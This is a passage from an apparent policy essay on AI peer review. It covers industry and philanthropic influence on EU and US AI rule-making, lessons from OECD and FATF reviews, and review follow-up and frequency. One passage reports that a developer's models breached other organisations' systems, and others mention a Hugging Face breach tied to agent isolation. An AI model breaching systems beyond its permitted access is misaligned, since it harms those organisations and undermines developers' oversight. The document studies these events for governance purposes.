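Shortly after receiving a grant, a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor. Its comments were also more similar in content to the donor's than other non-profits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments. The researchers checked that the similar wording didn't hide opposing opinions.

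Bertrand and colleagues conclude that companies use grants strategically and that this affects what agencies write. The timing supports their conclusion, although a company might also fund a group because it knows the group is about to comment on a subject they agree on. Similar wording also doesn't show that the company persuaded the agency, since an agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it.

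Examiners shouldn't treat a company and its grantee as two independent sources, though a grant doesn't make a submission false.

Most corporate charity probably has nothing to do with politics. In a later study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and colleagues estimated that political motives may explain 6.3% of giving by large American companies. Even that was 2.5 times what companies gave through political action committees, which fund election campaigns, and equal to 35% of federal lobbying spending.

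### The drafting of the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains some of the most precise standards available for a peer review, shows how headcounts can mislead. From September 2024, 13 experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the code and took comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers, as the Commission had invited a little over 30 model developers and about 350 other organisations.

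But the developers had far better access. They attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The other organisations joined crowded online meetings where they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's, and officials normally considered the top ten. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops but never did. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

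Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl campaign against corporate influence and relied partly on anonymous interviews. The Commission rejected their conclusion. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a spokesperson said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. This claim is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to developers. A better defence would be that the developers had to carry out the code and knew which measures were feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

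The workshops are evidence of unequal participation, and there is also some evidence of influence on the text. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the mandatory list of risks to an optional one, and the third draft moved it. The same draft weakened the rules on copyright. It required companies to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about third-party data, instead of carrying out "copyright due diligence" on it.

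These specific requests were followed by matching changes, but other pressures also favored those changes. US Vice President JD Vance had warned in February 2025 that EU regulation could kill AI, and the Commission had made European competitiveness a priority. The drafters may also have agreed with some of the objections.

Developers didn't get everything they wanted. The final code, published in July 2025, requires companies to analyse four named risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Discrimination is not among the four, but companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that one member of the European Parliament said developers had won concessions while provisions on rights and copyright had survived. Shortly before the code was published, Nemitz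 and Oueslati (2025) complained in an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission was giving a few American companies privileged access at the last stage.

Developers also had power that had little to do with workshops or money, because they could refuse to sign the voluntary code, as Meta eventually did. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Equal speaking time wouldn't have changed this. A voluntary peer review would have the same problem, which is a good reason to settle the standard before asking particular companies to join.

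The Commission also hired consultants to support the drafting. Their duties included preparing meetings and, according to insiders, summarising written submissions. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft while it was working on the code. Accenture owned the second firm and also owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had corporate members including Apple, Google and Meta. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. Whoever summarises hundreds of submissions decides what most readers will see, so examiners should write their own summaries.

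### Who sits on JTC 21

A committee called JTC 21 has published even less about who takes part. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set it up in 2021 to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. If the Commission approves a standard, companies that follow it can presume they comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. These standards don't cover frontier models as such, but examiners may one day use standards written the same way.

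Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they belonged to the committee. It found most of them on LinkedIn.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority, and said that the committee had more than 200 experts. But in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. It also said it held no official statistics.

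The two accounts are closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory's list was 45% non-corporate, and adding a few members or classifying some consultants differently could make that a majority. The list was also incomplete. If the committee had exactly 200 experts and all 143 people on the list belonged to it, the corporate share could have been anywhere from 39% to about 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. Outsiders can't determine the actual share without a published list of members.

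The headcount is also a poor guide to who decides, because national delegations vote on the draft standards. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers receive EU money to take part, but they cannot vote. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national committee came from civil society. A multinational can join several countries' national bodies, and one expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar points before it emerged that they had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, though they had to present their national committee's agreed position.

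The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a participating country can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry without joining a national body. By then the committee has settled most of the structure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that academics and civil society are formally allowed to take part throughout but often lack the money or don't know that they can.

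Industry has still lost at least one important argument. According to an expert on the committee, large American companies pushed hard for an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to be the basis for the rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. Despite the companies' numbers, the Commission ruled it unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people. The dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year, and that kind of delay is much harder on small companies than on Microsoft.

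Researchers Karen Yeung and Shaw propose taking the most contested standards away from such committees and having the Commission oversee "common specifications" instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman wrote that important questions about transparency remained and asked for a meeting to discuss them.

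### Political funds and philanthropy

Companies and philanthropists have both put large sums into AI policy. The following amounts are a rough guide, because they cover different periods and some are pledges:

| Money | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Elect American politicians who favour light national rules on AI | About $125 million raised by the end of 2025 |
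| Meta's political funds | Support state politicians friendly to AI | About $65 million planned as of February 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | Support politicians who favour AI safeguards | $20 million in February 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving | Reduce the risks of advanced AI | More than $300 million by 2023 |
| Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | General support | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 |
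| Humanity AI, a group of American foundations | Work on AI's effects on jobs, democracy and education, among other subjects | $500 million over five years, announced in 2025 |

The political totals almost certainly rose before the November 2026 congressional elections. Companies also pay for ordinary lobbying. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each.

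Critics of Leading the Future say it wants to frighten politicians out of regulating AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. The group says it wants one national standard instead of different laws in every state. Anthropic's spending has drawn the opposite complaint. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large companies.

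The most detailed charge against the philanthropists concerns policy fellowships. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said this network drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also said licensing rules for advanced AI might protect leading developers with links to Open Philanthropy. The organization had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

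Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that donors have no part in choosing or placing its fellows. Its defenders add that Congress has few technical experts and that fellows work for the offices that choose them. These are fair points, but a donor can influence policy without giving instructions. If a donor mostly funds people who already worry about catastrophic risk, they will raise that subject sincerely, without being told to. A company that lends engineers to a government raises the same concern.

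None of this proves that the money changed what governments did. *Hall of Mirrors* offers a method for testing that, but nobody appears to have applied it to AI philanthropy. A researcher could compare what groups wrote in consultations before and after a grant, and check whether officials adopted their proposals more often than similar proposals from groups the donor did not fund. The same test should cover money from developers. In 2025, OpenAI's non-profit parent announced a $50 million fund for community organisations and other non-profits. Examiners would want to know about those grants, even though they may not affect what recipients say about OpenAI.

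### The case for worrying less

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) is the strongest general evidence against the worry that money skews consultation. In it, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relationship between each side's resources and the outcome. Rich and poor groups often belonged to the same coalition, and most attempts to change policy failed, whoever made them. But the researchers also argued that existing policy already reflected earlier advantages, so a wealthy group might only need to prevent change. Frontier AI has few rules, so developers often want to prevent change.

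Defenders of industry participation are right that consultations need expertise and that expertise costs money. The Commission says that technical standards depend on industry specialists, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a useful rule on testing models without people who have tested one. But in the JTC 21 dispute, companies that knew a great deal about managing AI systems favoured a standard whose definition of risk suited organisations better than the public. Examiners can use a company's expertise on how a test works and still ask someone else whether the test is sufficient.

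Numerous submissions also need not persuade anyone. In AI consultations, businesses don't even send most of them, as Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found in *Lost in Translation*. They studied three consultations that published their responses:

| Consultation | Published responses | Companies and trade associations | Individuals | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | 447 | 30% | 36% | 15% |
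| United States, open models | 326 | 12% | 74% | 5% |
| Colombia, ethical AI | 73 | 25% | 1% | 4% |

The Colombian figure for companies covers the whole private sector, and academics sent more than half of Colombia's responses. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the three governments responded to what individuals told them. Individuals sent nearly three-quarters of the American submissions but seem to have achieved very little.

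Public interest groups also run most of the mass comment campaigns aimed at American agencies, according to *Policy Influence*. Coalitions do better when they recruit members of Congress, but these members side disproportionately with private interests. Comment volume is therefore probably the weakest of the six advantages, though Yackee and Yackee's finding about the share of business comments is a reason not to dismiss it.

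Rich groups oppose one another on some questions. Anthropic and Meta have funded opposing sides of American AI politics, and large publishers fought the developers over copyright in the EU code. But competitors can agree, as Google and Microsoft did on discrimination. Their opposition helps the public only on the questions they dispute, and only if officials can tell who is paying whom. For example, developers and safety philanthropists may argue about catastrophic risk while neither mentions the contractors who review violent images for an AI company.

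A poorer group can improve its chances by joining with different kinds of organisation. In the Niskanen Center interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar says that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of varied organisations. A trade union, a consumer group and an association of small software companies might together persuade an examiner who would have ignored each alone.

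### An invented count of 100 submissions

In this invented example, a secretariat asks whether developers should have to give outside assessors at least 20 working days with a new model before its release. It receives 100 submissions:

| Group | Submissions | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Organisations backed by large philanthropies | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| Others, such as unions and individual researchers | 15 | 11 | 4 |
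| Total | 100 | 41 | 59 |

The secretariat could truthfully report either that 59% of respondents oppose the proposal or, if it gave each group one vote, that two groups out of three support it.

The result of counting by group depends on how somebody defines the groups, even if the method may seem fairer. Suppose that 40 of the industry submissions come from AI developers, all against the proposal, and 20 come from companies that buy AI, which oppose it by 14 to six. If the secretariat treats developers and buyers as separate groups, the result becomes a tie, with two groups on each side, even though no respondent has changed its mind.

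The secretariat could instead count independent sources of money. The 54 industry opponents turn out to be nine large companies, their subsidiaries and associations that they fund. The six industry supporters have no connection with one another. Two foundations provide most of the money for the 24 philanthropy-backed supporters, and a third pays for the lone opponent. The 15 other respondents are all independent. On this count, the proposal wins by 19 to 14:

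| Source of money | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 6 | 9 |
| Philanthropy | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 14 |

This method stops companies and foundations from multiplying their votes, but it is unfair to some grantees, because twelve charities that share a funder may have reached the same conclusion through separate research. The method also gives a lone researcher the same vote as a company with thousands of employees.

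These counts cannot establish whether assessors need 20 days. A single submission with dated records from earlier evaluations would be more useful than the other 99 if it showed when assessors found the serious flaws. The secretariat would have a strong reason to support the proposal if assessors found most of these flaws after the second week, but the industry's objection would be much stronger if they found almost all of them in the first three days. The report should say that most of industry opposed the proposal and most other respondents supported it, set out their reasons, and then explain which reasons the evidence supports.

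### What might reduce the advantage

Paying people to take part is the most direct remedy. The European Commission gives the four organisations that represent societal interests and small businesses in standards work a total of about €4.2 million a year, which covers all subjects, not just AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that this money offset most of their costs but the length of the process remained a problem. California's utilities regulator pays consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. This rewards useful work, but a group has to spend the money first and may not get it back.

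An AI review would be cheaper. A secretariat could pay 20 small groups for five days' work each, at €500 a day, for €50,000. The money should come from a common fund, because a developer that paid its critics directly would create the problem that *Hall of Mirrors* describes. The secretariat should pay for each group's work whether or not the examiners agree with it.

Disclosure would let examiners see which submissions are connected. Each respondent could name any developer that funds it, anyone who provides more than a tenth of its income, and any clients it represents. Naming clients matters because much lobbying by lawyers escapes American disclosure rules, as Libgober and Carpenter (2024) explain in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*. But disclosure can also expose vulnerable groups to pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its non-profit critics during its legal dispute with Elon Musk and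 asked about their funding. Encode, one of the groups, denied that Musk had funded it and called the demand intimidation. A group with good reason to fear reprisals should be able to give the secretariat the names of its small donors in confidence.

Reserved seats can help where open consultation has failed. Feinstein argues in *Identity-Conscious Administrative Law* that open comment procedures don't fulfil their democratic promise because well-resourced groups use them disproportionately. But a seat helps little if its holder has no vote or too little paid time to read the papers. The JTC 21 example is partly encouraging, since the organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to adopt the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied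 that those rules would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. A reasonable compromise would let companies advise on any question but not vote on whether their own practices meet the standard.

A panel of randomly selected citizens has no clients or donors. Belgium convened one with 60 members in 2024 to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Such a panel would be good at questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster medical research, but poor at finding out whether a company's logs are complete. Money can still influence the panel through the experts who brief it, so the organisers should name those experts and let the citizens ask for others.

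Meeting logs cost little to publish and quickly reveal unequal access. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 2025 meetings of 13 European commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules and found that 84% were with business groups and 7.8% with civil society, according to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). But a log that lists only names and dates can't show influence. Officials should add a sentence on what each visitor asked for, so that researchers can check whether the text changed afterwards. If examiners meet a developer to discuss the standard itself, they should offer its critics a meeting of the same length before the next draft. EEB's *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society* reports that in August 2026 the Commission assured critics of its consultation reforms that targeted consultations would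 complement public ones, not replace them. That promise would not prevent another series of developer-only workshops.

A duty to answer submissions would make it harder for officials to ignore poorer groups, but the EPA's experience suggests that if officials must answer every detailed point, organisations with lawyers will write the most points and take up most of the staff's time. A secretariat that answers similar submissions together should therefore also set the same word limit for everyone. A technical annex could be longer if it contains evidence rather than further argument. The answer should name the passage that changed or explain why nothing did, so that a charity with one employee can see whether its two weeks of work made any difference.

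## What happens after the report

A charity that gives evidence to a review can find out within weeks whether its evidence changed the report, but it may take years to learn whether the report had any wider effect. That effect depends largely on what examiners, governments and customers do after the report is published.

### Follow-up tools, from mild to severe

Publication is the mildest tool. It takes little effort but depends on people outside the review paying attention. A delegate to the OECD's bribery group told Jongen that a negative report on the delegate's country had "hardly caused a stir" at home.

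A deadline for a progress report forces officials to explain themselves again. Lehtonen's *Harder governance built on soft foundations* compares three review programmes run by the OECD and the International Energy Agency, and shows that some are much stricter about follow-up than others. The environmental reviews merely encourage governments to report back after five years. Each economic survey checks what the country did about the previous recommendations, and the energy agency publishes a brief update every year between reviews.

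The bribery group can also make a country repeat an evaluation once or twice before moving on to the next phase. Delegates dread this because it takes up the time of many officials in several ministries. One told Jongen that a repeat would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". In several cases, the threat alone persuaded a country to make at least a minimal effort.

If that fails, the group can write to the responsible minister or send a high-level mission to meet ministers and senior officials. It has sent missions to Argentina, Brazil, Japan, Russia and Sweden. A mission reaches people who can change laws and budgets, which the delegates at the group's meetings often can't do.

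Public listing is harsher, because it names the countries that have fallen short and invites others to treat them differently. The harshest measures cost the reviewed party money directly, through lost access to markets or more expensive insurance. American nuclear operators, for example, risk higher insurance premiums after a poor INPO rating. The bribery group once threatened to blacklist British companies because the United Kingdom was not complying with the convention. Jongen credits the threat with helping bring about the UK Bribery Act, though a bribery scandal had also put the government under pressure.

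### What participants think of the bribery reviews

In 2015 Jongen sent a survey to 192 delegates and OECD staff who had worked in the bribery group, and 74 replied. She also interviewed 17 participants between 2014 and 2020. Most respondents thought the reviews worked well as a process:

| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Without the group, it would be difficult to learn what other members do about bribery | 84% |
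| The group exerts peer pressure to a large extent or completely | 76% |
| The group exerts public pressure to a large extent or completely | 51% |
| "I feel under pressure" to carry out its recommendations (delegates only) | 90% |
| Its reports are accurate to a large extent or completely | 72% |
| It promotes mutual learning to a large extent or completely | Just under 70% |

The record on enforcement was much worse. An OECD publication that Jongen cites found that 21 of the 44 member countries had never concluded a foreign bribery case. According to Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, the number of countries that actively enforced the convention fell from seven to four between 2018 and 2020, although six countries increased their efforts.

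The interviews help explain the difference. A delegate may feel embarrassed in Paris, but colleagues in the finance ministry, who have never attended a meeting, feel no such pressure. Bribery abroad also has few visible victims at home, so it rarely becomes a political priority. Many prosecutors lacked money and staff, but governments had often chosen to spend those resources on other crimes. "At the end of the day, it is all about political will," one delegate said, and many others agreed.

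Scandals could quickly create the political will to act. Germany enforced its anti-corruption law more actively after a corruption scandal at Siemens, the engineering company. Jongen points out that by the time a scandal breaks, reviewers may already have identified the gaps in the law and proposed remedies, so a report that a government has ignored for years can become useful. A report on how well AI developers isolate their agents might have become useful in the same way after the Hugging Face breach.

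Jongen's study is good evidence of how participants experience the reviews but, as she acknowledges, weaker evidence of what the reviews achieve. Delegates may overrate a process they have worked on for years, and the 118 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. Even a delegate who correctly remembers that a law changed after a review cannot know whether the government would have changed it anyway.

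### From opinions to conduct

Counting the recommendations that governments adopt avoids some of these problems. *Can economic surveillance make a difference?* (Edwards, 2013) describes a project in which university students checked 1,680 recommendations from the OECD's economic surveys of 24 countries. By the next survey, governments had adopted 52% of them at least in part and were considering another 28%. But a finance ministry may welcome a recommendation because it had already planned the reform.

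Edwards tried to get around this by looking at countries in economic crisis, where he expected reform to be harder. These countries adopted 60% of their recommendations, compared with 51% elsewhere, which he took as a sign that the reviews had an effect. This is less convincing than it looks, because he counted a country as in crisis if it had an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. IMF loans usually come with conditions, which often require reforms similar to those the OECD recommends.

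Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, came closer to measuring conduct. They studied foreign companies in Vietnam from countries inside and outside the OECD's anti-bribery convention. Asking companies directly about bribes would have been useless, since those at greater risk of prosecution have more reason to lie.

They used a list experiment instead. Each company in one randomly chosen group sees a list of harmless activities and says how many it has carried out, without saying which. Companies in the other group see the same list plus paying a bribe. If the first group averages 1.40 activities and the second 1.65, the difference of 0.25 suggests that about 25% of companies paid the bribe, but nobody can tell which ones.

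The researchers compared companies before and after 2010, when the bribery group began the third phase of its reviews. Earlier phases focused on countries' laws. In the third phase, examiners asked how governments had handled particular cases, and their reports could describe a company's conduct in detail. All members knew the review schedule from the start, so companies had reason to change their behaviour well before examiners visited their home country.

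Before the third phase, companies from member countries, mostly Japanese and South Korean, were slightly more likely to bribe than those from non-members, mostly Taiwanese and Singaporean. Afterwards, the share of member-country companies that paid bribes when registering a business in Vietnam fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while the share of non-member companies that did so rose. A similar test of bribes for government contracts was inconclusive.

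This is the best evidence here that a peer review changed conduct, but the improvement came almost entirely from companies whose home countries actively enforced the convention. Among companies from member countries that enforced it weakly, bribery did not change. The threat of appearing in a report may have stopped these companies from bribing more, while a real risk of prosecution seems to have made others bribe less. In the four years after the third phase began, OECD countries opened 150 new investigations, up from 80 in the previous four.

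The rise in bribery by companies from non-member countries complicates the result. Jensen and Malesky's comparison assumes that bribery by member-country companies would otherwise have followed the same upward trend. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) examine another possibility, which they call regulatory leakage, in which restraint by companies under a regime leads companies outside it to do more of what the regime restricts. Vietnamese officials, for example, may have demanded more from companies that were still willing to pay. *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, from the Duke Center for International Development, reports that the increase among non-members was large enough to offset the decline among members. In their summary of the work, Jensen and Malesky call the effect on bribery worldwide an open question.

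AI could have the same problem. If reviewed developers refuse to sell a dangerous capability and customers buy it from an unreviewed competitor, every reviewed company may improve while the public is no safer. Examiners should therefore also watch what happens outside the membership.

### How the FATF lists countries

The FATF uses public listing more than any other body described here. Countries that do badly in its evaluations usually get about a year to improve. If they don't, the FATF can place them on its "grey list" and agree an action plan with each government. It updates the list three times a year and sends a team to check that reforms are under way before it removes a country. A separate "black list" names the countries with the most serious failings. For a few of these, including Iran and North Korea, the FATF asks its members to take countermeasures such as restricting financial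 transactions.

The FATF cannot itself punish a country commercially, Lawfare notes in a review of a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, who argues that banks do so instead. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries and that listing led many more states to criminalize terrorist financing. In a talk published by the UCLA International Institute, Morse said that people and companies in listed countries face delayed payments and higher banking costs, which become a political problem for their governments.

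Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether banks react this strongly. They call the explanation plausible but the evidence for it "mixed at best". Morse's main estimate was that the amount a listed country's banks owed to lenders abroad fell by about 14%. One problem is that missing data had reduced the sample behind this estimate from 47 listed countries to ten. Other researchers used a fuller sample and found a fall of about 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid.

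Banks may have better information than the list provides. Many buy detailed reports on individual clients, so they learn little from a warning about a whole country. But governments fear being listed and often change their laws to avoid it. Officials may pass reforms because they believe banks will leave, even if the banks would have stayed. That influence could fade if enough governments were listed and noticed little damage.

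Governments may also do only what gets them off the list, such as passing a law that nobody enforces. The FATF rates results separately, which helps to expose this.

### Misuse and other side effects

Listing can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A bank may find it cheaper to stop serving a listed country than to check each customer, so a small exporter can lose its trade finance and a migrant can find it harder to send money home. Charities that work in conflict zones have had similar trouble moving money to their projects.

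Some governments have also used FATF rules as an excuse to restrict their critics. One of the FATF's 40 Recommendations is that countries protect non-profit organisations from abuse by people who finance terrorism. In December 2020, a year after the FATF published a critical evaluation of Turkey, the country passed a law that expanded inspections of non-profits and let the interior minister suspend staff who faced terrorism charges. Human rights groups objected that Turkish prosecutors often brought such charges against peaceful activists. Despite the new law, the FATF put Turkey on its grey list in 2021 and urged it not to disrupt legitimate non-profit work.

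In the same year, the FATF acknowledged that countries were misapplying its standards and harming non-profits, among others. In 2023, after governments had cited the old wording for two decades, it revised the recommendation to make clear that measures should be proportionate and focus on organisations at risk.

AI reviewers could easily make the same mistake. If they told a developer to tighten control over sensitive information, its managers might cut off outside researchers or punish employees who speak to reviewers. A government told to prevent misuse of open models might restrict academics who study them. Reviewers should therefore say what a recommendation does not require, and ask the people it is most likely to harm to read the wording before publication. On the next visit, they should also check whether the recommendation has been misused.

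### After a poor AI review

A review of a developer or a government could use all six tools:

| Tool | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The secretariat names each broken commitment | The secretariat publishes the findings and the government's reply |
| Progress report | Due after 30 days, then monthly until the company fixes the problem | Due after six months |
| Repeat visit | Examiners recheck the failed commitments at the company's expense | Examiners choose new cases and trace how officials handled them |
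| High-level mission | Examiners meet the board without the chief executive | Examiners meet the minister and offer to brief parliament |
| Public listing | The company stays on a list until examiners confirm the repair | The government stays on a list until examiners confirm the reform |
| Market access or insurance | Customers suspend purchases, or insurers raise premiums | Other governments limit trade in AI products or chips |

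The secretariat and the examiners could use the first five tools on their own if the members had agreed to them in advance. They should normally start with the mildest, but a developer that is running an unsafe system should not get a month to write a progress report. Examiners who find such a problem should tell the company's board and the relevant authorities the same day.

Somebody else would have to impose the commercial penalties, most likely the developer's large customers, especially governments, which can require a clean review in their purchasing rules. Private customers may react less. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents has little reason to care whether the developer ran a biological weapons test on time, and it may have its own tests for the risks it does care about, much as banks have their own reports on clients.

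Regulators and prosecutors could act on a poor review too. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The Vietnam results support keeping that possibility open, since reviews appeared to reduce bribery only where companies faced active enforcement at home. But if prosecutors automatically received every file, the developer's lawyers would tell staff to say as little as possible. A workable rule would give authorities the published findings and any evidence of immediate danger, and let them use their own powers to obtain the rest.

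Penalties against governments are harder to design. Suppose an AI safety institute does badly because it has only six employees. If other institutes stopped sharing test results with it, the country would know less about dangerous models. Lending it staff would do more good. If the minister has the money but refuses to hire anyone, listing makes more sense.

Listing would also work far better on small countries than on the United States or China. Most countries on the FATF's lists have been developing countries. According to Lehtonen, even the OECD's ordinary reviews are often blunter about small members than large ones. An AI list that named countries like Kenya but never those where the leading developers are based would soon lose respect.

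### Why companies and governments might withdraw

A developer has the most reason to leave a review just after it reads a damaging draft. Suppose membership is worth $10 million a year to the developer in contracts and public trust, and a damaging report would cost it $40 million. If the chance of such a report is one in five, the expected cost is $8 million and the developer joins. Once it sees a damaging draft, the chance is close to one, and leaving looks less costly than staying if it prevents publication.

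Heavier penalties make this worse. If a poor report cost $60 million, the expected cost would be $12 million and the same developer would never join. Heavier penalties could still be reasonable if customers also made membership more valuable by buying only from reviewed companies.

The simplest protection is a rule that a member who leaves during a review cannot stop the report. The secretariat would publish whatever the examiners had established, along with the date the company withdrew and any questions it had refused to answer. Since leaving would no longer save the $40 million, the company might as well stay and write a reply. Similarly, a country under review by the bribery group cannot block the group's report.

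Companies could also have better reasons to leave the peer review than a bad grade. Reviewers might leak a security flaw or request information that three regulators already collect, or the process might burden members while an unreviewed competitor takes their customers. A government could withdraw after an election, or because its intelligence agencies objected to foreign examiners. The secretariat should ask departing members for their reasons and publish them, since a complaint about leaks deserves a different response from a complaint about a bad grade.

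Participants may be more willing to stay if they helped design the process. Bao and Hall cite research suggesting that states comply better with treaties they helped negotiate, particularly when negotiations began with wide disagreement. Developers should therefore have a say in the procedure, such as how examiners store files and how a company can appeal. Giving them the same influence over the standard would be risky, as the drafting of the EU code showed.

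### When a developer rewrites its promise

A company can stay in a review and still avoid a bad result by changing the standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

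The change is defensible because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep is worth little. A policy's text also doesn't determine what a company will do. For example, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after discovering that its models had breached other organisations' systems.

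Anthropic made the promise and also decided when it had become too burdensome to keep. If examiners had tested the company only against its current policy, a decision to continue without adequate safeguards could have failed in January and passed in March. Examiners should judge each decision by the version of the policy in force when the company made it, and report any weakening of the policy as a separate finding.

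Companies should be able to change their policies between reviews, because they also need to strengthen them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Developers could be allowed to tighten a commitment immediately but required to give 60 days' notice before loosening one. During that time, examiners could publish an opinion on the company's reasons, though the company could still go ahead. Commitments that all members share, such as a minimum set of tests, should change only if the members agree.

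Anthropic's new condition also allows a more constructive use of peer review. Whether a company has a significant lead depends on its competitors' work, which it can only partly observe. Examiners who had seen inside several developers could tell each of them whether the others had adequate safeguards or were willing to pause on the same terms, without revealing how capable anyone's unreleased model was. A developer that assumes its rivals would continue might then learn that they were waiting for the same assurance.

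### How often to review

Reviews of foreign aid now come every five or six years. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its capability index. A five-year review cycle would span roughly 37 periods of that length.

This comparison exaggerates how quickly a review would go out of date, because a company may release six models in a year and keep the same board, incident team and safety framework. Examiners need to know whether the person with the authority to stop a release saw the test results for the latest model, but they don't need to check every seven weeks who that person is.

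Lehtonen's comparison of three OECD programmes shows that both long and short review cycles have drawbacks. Economic surveys appear every 18 to 24 months, energy reviews every four to five years and environmental reviews every eight to nine. By the time of the next environmental review, many of the officials who received the last report have moved to other jobs, and nobody feels responsible for its recommendations. Frequent reviews keep up the pressure but can exhaust the officials who answer the questions, and they may come too soon for a new policy to have had any effect.

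Reviews triggered by events would suit the pace of AI development better. A major release could trigger a short check of whether the developer had run the promised tests and recorded its decision. An incident could trigger an inquiry into what failed, like METR's work after the Hugging Face breach, except that reviewers would have a right of access instead of needing an invitation.

Developers will have a reason to avoid whatever triggers a new review. If only a "release" counts, a company can call its new model a preview or use it internally for months. A better trigger would be the first time anyone outside the development team uses the model for real work. Making incidents a trigger can discourage companies from reporting them, so examiners should also be able to start an inquiry based on a report from an employee, a victim or another developer. Companies that disclose a problem promptly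 could get a narrower inquiry than those that hide it.

Triggered reviews would also miss a developer that releases nothing and reports no incidents, even if its monitoring was too poor to notice a problem. Fixed reviews are still needed to cover such developers, and they let examiners compare companies on the same questions at about the same time.

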